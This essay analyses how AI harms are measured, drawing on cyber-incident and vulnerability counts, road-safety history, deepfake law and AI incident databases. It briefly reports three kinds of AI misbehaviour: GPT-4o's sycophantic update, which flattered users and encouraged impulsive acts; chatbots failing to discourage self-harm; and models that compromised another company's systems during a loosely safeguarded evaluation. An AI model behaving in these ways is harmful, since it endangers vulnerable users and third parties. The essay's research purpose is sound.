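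At the average pace of fiscal 2025, about 55 reports would have arrived in 16 days. The actual number was about 15 times that, and five times what September's rate would have given, though that rate was only days old. The best-window formula assumes gradual drift, so after a jump like this, a window that reaches far back into September won't give a sensible estimate.

It is less clear what the jump consisted of. Reports of breaches are not independent, because many companies use the same suppliers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on a single service, run by the company Plaid, that led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more than twice as many reports as the regulator received in early October. The article also cites a private survey that found 52 breaches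 at cloud suppliers in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer.

The October figures could therefore reflect 15 times as many attacks, or a much smaller increase concentrated on shared suppliers. The right countermeasure depends on which it was, because securing a few dozen suppliers takes different work from securing thousands of their customers. *Double Trouble* also reports a suspected link between many of the breaches and AI tools, but the published counts do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

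### What changed more slowly

Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's figures in Greig's article. They grew by about 11% a month, close to the 10% assumed earlier. The series shows how quickly AI can change a count, although it counts disclosed flaws rather than incidents.

The number of security flaws recorded in 2026 repeatedly exceeded forecasts. In July, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026), a post from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reported that the count was running more than 46% above the original forecast and was on course for about 66,000 by the end of the year. The count had passed 67,000 by late September, when experts projected 96,000 for the year. By mid-November it was over 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck data reported in *Deux fois plus de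 failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

VulnCheck's figures on exploitation changed much less. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited was 1.4% of the number published. Flaws found with AI were about as likely to be exploited as the rest (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%), though a rate based on only 14 cases could easily be off by a quarter or more.

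| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws | About 450 (second half of 2025) | 495 |
| Newly exploited ÷ newly published | 1.9% (first half of 2025) | 1.4% |
| Median time from publication to exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Share of exploited flaws in use by publication day | 24% (2024), 29% (2025) | 23% |

The earlier ratio in this table comes from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and the 2024 share comes from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

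In a longer series, the ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and has fallen by roughly 2% a month since. It therefore becomes outdated, but about five times more slowly than the monthly number of flaws did in 2026.

The old count of exploited flaws was also a better guide to what would happen next than the ratio of exploited to published flaws. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws grew by 45% and the number of newly exploited ones by only 10%. A forecast that kept the old ratio would have predicted about 650 exploited flaws, a third too many, while one that repeated the old count would have been about 10% too low. A ratio is likely to last only if its two parts rise and fall for the same reasons. AI had made flaws much easier to find, but attackers apparently still had limited time to use them, or limited need for more.

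That limit may not hold. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly pace about two thirds higher. Its count is narrower than VulnCheck's and includes July and August, when disclosures peaked. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years late, so the recent figures will probably rise. VulnCheck sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so a finding that few flaws matter suits its business. Harm could still grow even if the ratio stayed steady. If the same measure were still 1.4% with 100,000 flaws published, attackers would have started exploiting about 1,400 in under a year, compared with 884 in 2025.

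Measurements of attack speed also become outdated. The median time to exploitation fell by a third, although the surge in new flaws could explain part of the fall, because it increased the share of flaws available to attackers that were recent.

The kinds of harm and the weak points changed least. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An earlier NCSC assessment predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws and lead to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. This prediction held up much better than the numerical forecasts, but it was also much easier to get right because it contained no number.

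This suggests that analysts of AI harm should treat some kinds of data as out of date sooner than others. Levels, such as incidents per month, need to come from the last few weeks. The success rate of a particular attack against a particular model should no longer be used once either one changes. Ratios may hold for a year or so, but analysts need to check them against a longer series. They can reasonably pool several years of evidence about which weaknesses lead to harm, and what kind of harm, though attackers may turn to other weaknesses once defenders fix one. That evidence is often enough for a company to choose a countermeasure, such as finding its forgotten access keys, without knowing this month's attack rate.

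### Categories

Pooling data over several years requires categories that stay useful for the whole period. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based classification created before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Constantly revising the categories does not solve the problem, because each new scheme prevents comparison with earlier years.

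Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that some new techniques for attacking AI systems already fall outside the categories that security analysts use for conventional attacks. An incident can also be hard to classify as either an accident or an attack. Matias and Zhang write that in summer 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards, and their models compromised another AI company's systems, though apparently nobody had meant to attack that company.

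Categories based on harm should go out of date more slowly. One scheme used by the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported incidents, sorts them by outcomes such as financial loss or damage to health, which will still make sense whatever replaces the transformer. Haddon's definition of the agent of injury as energy had the same advantage, since it also covered cars not yet designed. Another AIID scheme sorts incidents by the system's goal, the AI method and the technical cause of failure. This is more useful to an engineer looking for a fix, but the list of methods will need regular updating.

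An incident database can use both kinds of scheme, as AIID does. But Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of AIID's classifications to the whole database, and Krawczyk and colleagues found these optional fields filled in inconsistently. When a scheme changes, coders could classify a sample of incidents under both the old and new versions, which would show how much of an apparent trend comes from the change in definitions. They could also track the share of incidents classified as "other", since a rise is an early sign that the technology has changed.

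Researchers can reclassify old incidents only if the original records contain enough detail. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all AIID entries have the basic fields, including a description of the event, its approximate date, the system and the people harmed. A researcher in 2030 could sort those descriptions into categories that do not exist yet, but could do little with an entry containing only a code from 2026.

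## How long does it take to turn a known hazard into a working countermeasure?

An incident record that identifies forgotten access keys as a hazard prevents nothing until companies find and cancel the keys. In road safety, the gap between recognizing a hazard and acting on it has often lasted longer than any AI model stays in service. This gap has five stages: someone first warns of the hazard, enough people accept the evidence, a countermeasure becomes available, the law requires it, and it reaches most of the cars or people at risk. The stages can overlap or happen in a different order, and the delay at each has its own causes.

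### Seat belts

The American Medical Association and the National Safety Council were recommending seat belts before American carmakers sold them. According to Kahane's 2015 study for NHTSA, Ford and Chrysler offered lap belts as an option on some 1956 models, Wisconsin required them in the front seats of new cars in 1961, about half the states had such laws by 1964, and the first federal standard took effect on 1 January 1968.

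Good evidence on how well seat belts work came after the law. Early studies compared belted and unbelted people in crashes, and estimated that belts prevented between 35% and 78% of deaths or serious injuries. Researchers suspected that these figures were too high, because people who buckled up also drove more carefully, and some who escaped unhurt may have falsely claimed to be wearing a belt. In 1974 and 1975, NHTSA sent trained teams to investigate crashes involving 21,000 front-seat occupants, so that analysts could compare crashes of similar severity. The agency later estimated that a lap belt alone prevents 27% of front-seat deaths in cars.

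By then cars had belts, but most people did not wear them. From September 1973, new cars would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this, Congress intervened, and NHTSA dropped the requirement after 14 months. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010), mainly a history of the air bag, reports that only 14% of drivers wore belts in 1983. States began to require people to wear belts in 1984, and use reached about 60% in the early 1990s and 84% in 2009. Belts took 12 years to go from optional extra to federal requirement, and it took about another 25 for most Americans to wear them habitually.

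### Air bags

Low belt use was also the argument for air bags, which protect people without their having to do anything. General Motors fitted them to as many as 10,000 cars from the 1974 to 1976 model years, then stopped, citing a lack of consumer interest. Politics caused the next delay. In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to install either air bags or automatic belts, which fasten themselves, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had not justified the cancellation, and remarked that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag. A new rule in 1984 again let carmakers choose between the two. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring air bags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

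By the time that law took full effect, air bags had killed dozens of children. To pass the federal crash test, a car had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at up to 30 miles an hour, so the bag had to inflate hard and fast. Even in a minor collision, the bag could hit a small child close to the dashboard with its full force.

NHTSA warned parents in 1991 about using child seats in cars with air bags. That year its crash investigators confirmed the first death caused by an air bag, and in 1993 they confirmed the first death of a child. They then looked for every such case in the country and examined each one. By mid-November 1996, NHTSA knew of 31 children and 19 drivers killed by air bags in minor or moderate crashes.

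A harm rate based on 31 deaths would have an error of about 18%, but the investigators could see what was wrong without a precise rate because the cases were so alike. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) reports that the infants were in rear-facing seats, which put their heads near the dashboard. Most of the older children wore no belt or wore it incorrectly, and braking had thrown them forward just before the bag opened. Ten of the 21 drivers known by February 1997 were no taller than five feet two inches.

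The total number of lives saved had hidden the danger to child passengers. NHTSA estimated that by February 1997 air bags had saved 1,639 drivers and killed 21, a ratio of 78 to one. On the passenger side, they had saved 189 people and killed 40, including 38 children, a ratio of less than five to one.

NHTSA proposed an easier test on 6 January 1997, so that carmakers could fit less powerful airbags, and made it final 72 days later. Most commenters agreed, but the Center for Auto Safety and a group of parents objected that more adults would die with weaker bags. NHTSA accepted that unbelted adults might lose some protection in faster crashes, and treated the change as a temporary measure. Carmakers redesigned the bags for the 1998 and 1999 models. A further rule in 2000 required bags that do not inflate, or inflate gently, when a child is in the seat, and all new light vehicles had to comply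 by September 2007.

None of this changed the air bags already on the road, and more than 56 million vehicles had them on the driver's side alone. For those cars the countermeasure was to move children to the back seat. In 1996, 78% of parents in one survey thought the front seat of a car with a passenger air bag was safe for a child of eight or under, but by 2002 only 18% did. In crash records from three states, the share of children aged three and under who were riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, and air bag deaths in that age group fell by about two thirds. Seating changed much less among children aged 8 to 12, and their deaths fell only a little. The difference between the age groups is good evidence that the change in seating, and not just the new bags, saved children.

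NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed air bag deaths up to the start of that year, 180 of them children. Nearly 90% of the deaths were in vehicles made before 1998. Air bags saved an estimated 27,022 people over roughly the same period, so NHTSA was right to keep them. But carmakers fitted the dangerous design to millions of cars in the six years between NHTSA's first warning to parents and the new test.

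### Stability control and the age of cars

Electronic stability control met much less resistance. It first appeared on luxury cars, in the 1995 model year according to insurers' records and 1997 according to NHTSA's. Researchers then had to wait for enough crash data on equipped cars, and NHTSA published its first statistical analysis in 2004. In the rule itself, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), NHTSA estimated that the system prevents 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles.

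Carmakers were already planning to fit stability control to 71% of new vehicles by 2011. NHTSA required it anyway, because the system was expensive enough that some buyers would otherwise have gone without, and because Congress had asked for a rule on rollovers. The agency estimated that about a quarter to 30% of the lives stability control would eventually save each year would be due to the requirement, and that the rest would have been saved without it.

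Every new car had stability control by the 2012 model year, but most cars on the road are not new. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), from the insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute, estimates that stability control was available on 80% of registered vehicles in 2023 and should reach 95% in 2034, 39 years after its introduction. Automatic emergency braking, introduced in 2006, was on about 28% of vehicles in 2023 and should reach 95% in 2045, also after 39 years. Automotive Fleet reported an older estimate of 31 years for side air bags and antilock brakes.

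The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, a tenth older than a decade earlier, according to the National Safety Council. Legislation speeds the spread of new features only modestly. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) calculated that requiring certain features on all 2016 models would get them into 95% of vehicles at most six years sooner.

When owners can add a countermeasure to old equipment, nobody has to wait for that equipment to wear out. By June 2001, for example, every heavy trailer on American roads, old or new, had reflective tape on its sides and rear. NHTSA found that the tape reduced collisions with the sides and backs of trailers in the dark by 29%.

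### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol took far longer to address. In 1923, refiners began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, which stops engines knocking. The additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey in October 1924. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton correctly warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. Engineers already knew that alcohol also prevented knocking.

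A government committee concluded in 1926 that it had no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, and asked for more research. Scientists paid by the lead and motor industries did most of that research for the next forty years, and they held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. Harm was hard to prove because almost everyone was breathing in lead, which left few unexposed people for comparison.

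Unleaded petrol reached filling stations in 1974 largely because carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins them. The Environmental Protection Agency had also ordered a gradual cut in lead for health reasons. The industry fought the order in court and lost in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the fall in petrol lead, so some of the best evidence of harm came from removing the lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, 71 years after the conference, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

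### Intimate deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. The news site Motherboard reported on them that December, and Reddit closed the forum in February 2018. Virginia made sharing such images a crime in 2019. The same year the security firm Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could locate online were pornographic.

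Congress had the warning and the evidence by then, but it did not pass a law against publishing these images for another six years. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and civil liberties groups feared that a duty to remove images quickly would lead platforms to delete lawful material. Pressure grew after boys at several schools made fake nudes of their classmates in 2023, and again when fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that December, but the House ran out of time and both chambers had to start again. The president signed the act on 19 May 2025.

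The act immediately made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms got another year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. During that year, around New Year 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress women in photographs. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal duty since 19 May 2026, almost eight and a half years after Motherboard's report.

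### The GPT-4o update

At the other extreme, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

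The delay before the release was much longer. Researchers had documented sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, by 2022, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results of its standard tests were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The sycophancy probably also came from relying on user approval. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and people sometimes reward agreement.

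Restoring the old version removed the worst of the flattery but did not fix the underlying problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of a bad product was closer to a recall than to the development of a new safety measure.

### Which delays does software remove?

The dates below are partly a matter of judgement, especially for when people accepted the evidence.

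| Countermeasure | First warning | Accepted evidence | Available | Legally required | Reached most cars or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | By 1956 | 1974–75 | 1956 | 1968 to fit, from 1984 to wear | Early 1990s |
| Air bags | 1971, over low belt use | 1983–84 | 1974 models | 1997–98 | By 2009 (82% of vehicles) |
| Air bags safer for children | 1991 | 1996 | 1998 models | 2007, all new vehicles | Deaths near zero by 2007 |
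| Stability control | Early 1990s, over rollovers | 2004 | 1995 models | 2012 models | About 2015 |
| Unleaded petrol | 1925 | Late 1970s | 1974 | 1996 | 1980s |
| Removal of intimate deepfakes | 2017 | 2019 | 2018 | 2026 | Unknown |
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | April 2025, before release | 27 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | Never | About 29 April 2025 |

Software can almost eliminate the last stage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everybody in a day, and a robotaxi company can correct its whole fleet with an update. But a faulty update spreads just as fast. The GPT-4o update reached all its users in two days. Air bags reached American cars over many years, which gave investigators some time to discover the danger to children while the number at risk was still growing.

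The earlier stages depend on people, and software does little to shorten them. Somebody still has to notice the harm. That was easy with GPT-4o because any user could see the flattery, but it would be much harder with a fault that affects one conversation in ten million. The company then has to act against something its customers like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Protests from drivers had similarly defeated the seat belt interlock.

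Laws take much longer to pass than AI models take to be replaced. Seven years and five months passed between the first report on deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. Claude models stayed in service for 12 to 25 months, so a developer could have introduced and retired roughly four to seven models in succession in that time. A law about a particular model would have been useless by the time it passed. The act avoids this problem because it covers images made by any technical means, and the harm to the person in the picture has not changed since 2017. Regulators can move faster once they have the evidence and the authority. NHTSA took 72 days for the air bag test, which is less than the time between the releases of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

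### Are the slow cases typical?

Leaded petrol is famous because it took so long to phase out, so a list of famous cases will exaggerate the usual delay. Hazards that a manufacturer fixed in a month are rarely written about. Less famous rules do seem to take less time. Tyre pressure monitors first appeared on 1997 models, Congress asked for a rule in 2000, NHTSA issued it in 2005, and all new cars had them by the 2008 model year. Going from the first monitors to all new cars still took 11 years, and this is also a selected case, since it ended in a rule.

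Selection matters less for the final stage. The Highway Loss Data Institute tracks about a dozen features, most of them little known, and nearly all take decades to reach 95% of vehicles.

Some of the time spent gathering evidence is worthwhile, because some warnings are wrong and some countermeasures do not work. Lists of late responses also leave these cases out. The 1968 standards required locks to stop the front seats of two-door cars from folding forward in a crash. In 1987 NHTSA found that the locks had no measurable effect on deaths or injuries. In its tests at 26.5 miles an hour, the weight of a passenger in the back broke the lock or tore out the front seat every time. In 2001 General Motors asked NHTSA to require daytime running lights. NHTSA waited for crash data, found a reduction of 0.1% that could easily have been chance, and denied the request in 2009.

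### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and daily life depend on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

These cases support the second half of the dilemma better than the first. By the 1970s, refineries and a whole national fleet depended on leaded petrol, and in 1997 NHTSA could change the next air bag but not the millions already in cars. Ignorance explains less of the delay, since Henderson and Hamilton described the danger of lead two years after it went on sale, and anyone who read about deepfakes in December 2017 could see who would suffer. In both cases, people with the power to act did not act on a warning because of money,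 politics or a demand for proof that was hard to meet. The air bag and GPT-4o fit the first half somewhat better because the tests in use missed the problem, although in both cases somebody had raised a concern beforehand.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that remain easy to correct after people discover a mistake, rather than relying on better forecasting. By that standard, a model that its developer can roll back in a day is safer than an open-weight model with the same fault.

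## What can today's counts of AI incidents show?

NHTSA's investigators looked for every air bag death in the country, but nobody does the same for AI. Anyone asking whether AI is causing more harm must rely mostly on two public collections of news reports, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both are growing quickly, but their growth is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

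### How the two collections gather cases

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing, academic paper or social media post to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group the submissions into incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026 and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors send in incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them. The database covers alleged harms and near misses as well as confirmed harm. It held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, and the incident numbers on its *Chatbot developers* page have since reached 1783.

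AIM collects its cases automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026, and by early October the OECD's combined total was about 18,100.

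A large share of the entries in that total describe no harm. Of 17 recent entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards. These included a warning from the UN's human rights chief, a television interview with the head of Anthropic and the launch of Meta's agent Muse. Two entries covered the same call by AI company leaders to slow development. In one of the nine incidents, a Ukrainian naval drone worked as designed and destroyed a Russian one.

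AIM's total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September, but about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. The OECD presumably removes or merges entries as well as adding them. Duplicates are likely because the system compares articles only within a four-day window, while lawsuits and court hearings may keep a single death in the news for years.

### Three things in one number

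In February 2026, a post on AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a headline in the *Guardian* attributed the finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale to a "study". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tell this story as a warning, because the post was only an informal review of new entries. The number of entries depends on three things:

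expected entries = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the collection

Suppose use of a chatbot triples in a year, harm per conversation halves, and each harm becomes a third more likely to be recorded. The number of recorded incidents doubles (3 × 0.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2), even though the average conversation has become safer.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. During 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million to 300 million. If all AI use had grown as fast as ChatGPT's, and the share of harms that reached AIID had stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by about 30% that year. Both assumptions are doubtful. AIID also covers robotaxis and facial recognition, whose use may have grown at a different rate, and journalists became much more interested in AI, which may have raised the share of harms reported.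 The 50% rise is therefore compatible with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous.

Probably only a small share of AI harms reach a collection. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it on. The collection then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, one in 64 would appear. If one of the filters let through three quarters instead, the number of entries would rise by 50% even though the amount of harm had not changed.

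Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral, the case will probably appear in both collections. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't, because no single borrower has the means to pursue a complaint and no journalist reports it.

AIID's count also depends on where its editors look. The database added 23 incidents a month in August and September 2024 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2024), 36 a month from November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Incident Roundup*, February 2026), and 49 a month from May to July 2026. But in the *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026, Atherton, who edits the database, warns readers not to treat clusters of new entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. Reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election had led him to search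 back through local news. Fifteen of the 148 incidents in that batch came from Kosovo. They included 14 of the 25 in the category for political influence, which would have been less than half the size without his search.

Entries also differ in how much harm they cover. One incident in the same batch covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes using a language model to rate each AIID incident's severity for 13 types of harm. These ratings help distinguish deaths from minor property damage, but they cannot correct for incidents that never reached the database.

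The OECD divides AIM's count by the number of news events about AI, and says that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of those events. This partly corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it doesn't measure harm per use. If newspapers publish more stories about AI companies' share prices, the share of incidents falls even if AI is just as harmful as before. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which is a good way to study media attention.

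### A test with self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues tested how well AIID tracks harm. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to report their mileage every year. The researchers compared these reports with AIID's self-driving incidents, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. They say this period lasted 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so either the length or the dates are wrong.

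AIID listed between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Shifting AIID's series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still easily be due to chance.

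With so few incidents, even a random sample would give a low correlation. If AIID had recorded a random sample of California's collisions, averaging 0.6 a month, and California's monthly total typically varied by half its average, the correlation would still be slightly below 0.4, because most of the variation in such small counts is chance. AIID's actual correlation of 0.123 is lower still, partly because the two sources cover different events. AIID's 75 self-driving incidents since 2014 come from several places and include Teslas that a human was supervising and a case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

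The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases that they had adapted from epidemiology, according to the level of incidents and the recent trend. The phases range from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare cases under effective control. AIID's data and California's gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of those matches would have happened by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

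κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two inspectors each rate 90 of 100 restaurants as clean and 10 as dirty. If they assigned these ratings at random, they would agree on about 82 restaurants (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 86, κ is only (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22. For self-driving cars, observed agreement was 15.3% and chance agreement was 9.7%, so κ was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062.

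κ slightly understates how well AIID matches California's data. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no known cases" phase. California's data never fell into that phase, so the two could agree only in the other 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is still far too weak for a regulator to rely on.

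The clearest failure concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In California's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In AIID, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following months because the accident attracted so much press coverage. The rise was well within the range of chance, but anyone using AIID to check whether taking Cruise's cars off the road reduced collisions would have found no sign of a reduction.

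Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the data. To show how this might work, they read AIID's case reports and pick out Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and withdrawal. These were important changes in the amount of self-driving. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test of whether experts could have identified the changes from AIID at the time.

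### Correcting for late reports

The mean reporting delay in AIID's self-driving data was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, so a small number of very late reports account for much of the mean. Some reports are late because nobody knew at first that AI was involved. In September 2026, AIID's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed a new entry about a knife attack on three small boys in Zurich in October 2024. The indictment had revealed that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan it.

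Because of such delays, the most recent months always look better than they were. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many cases have happened but not yet appeared. Suppose that an incident database usually has 20% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 50% a month later and 80% a month after that. At the end of October, its records might look like this:

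| Month | Incidents recorded so far | Usual share recorded by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| September | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| October | 4 | 20% | 20 |

The number of recorded incidents falls by three quarters, but the estimates suggest no change. October's estimate is very rough because it is a count of only four multiplied by five.

Nowcasting also assumes that delays stay the same. If the editors started working twice as fast, they would record eight of October's 20 incidents by the end of the month, and the correction would raise the eight to 40. Atherton's search for old cases in Kosovo instead adds many long delays to the data at once. Abraham and colleagues limited such errors by correcting only the last six months for self-driving cars and the last four for deepfakes. For deepfakes, they also never multiplied a count by more than five.

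### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in AIID from March 2017 to September 2025 and concluded that the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not rise sharply until 2023.

The researchers got the earlier date by adjusting for exposure. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can give a project a star, which works like a bookmark. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and let each star lose half its value every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake", since public interest makes incidents more likely to be reported.

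Stars are a poor measure of use. Someone may star a tool without ever running it, or make a thousand fake videos with it and add one star at most. People who use a paid website or a chatbot such as Grok add none. If those services grew faster than the eight tools, the calculation would show a false rise in harm per use.

The researchers tested how the result changed with different assumptions about how quickly stars lose value. In this test, the jump came in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 with 24 months, the half-life they had chosen for the main analysis. A rise appears every time, but its date depends on the half-life. All of these tests use the same stars, so they cannot show whether stars track use.

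The date also depends on very few cases. AIID lists about 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, roughly ten in total, and about half that rate in the 15 months before. When the researchers divided the data into five periods instead of three, the risk did not rise clearly above its long-term average until January 2023. In 2025 it fell back almost to that average because the number of stars had grown so much, even though incidents were at their highest ever, at 13.2 a month. The researchers leave open whether deepfake tools had become less harmful relative to how much they were used.

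We can safely conclude that reported deepfake incidents increased greatly and have not gone away. The count rose from 0.7 a month to 6.7 in the period from January 2023 to January 2025, a change far too large to be chance. These data cannot show how much of the increase came from more deepfakes, more harmful deepfakes or more attention from journalists.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful events to count, and over what period. An analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. If exposure grows, the trend is "mitigating" when harm per exposure falls and "escalating" when it rises. If exposure shrinks, the trend is "receding" when harm per exposure falls and "concentrating" when it rises. When the evidence is too weak, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable.

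Their main example is the number of Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

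Harmful conversations increased by two thirds, but harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, though the result it gives is about right.) Nobody counted any of these conversations. The estimates rest on a chain of assumptions:

- ChatGPT's weekly users grew in a straight line between published figures, from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States.
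- ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%, equals its share of users. This gives 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
- In every week of both years, 0.15% of the users of every chatbot had one relevant conversation. OpenAI published this percentage in October 2025 for ChatGPT users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
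- Every chatbot responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own successive models.

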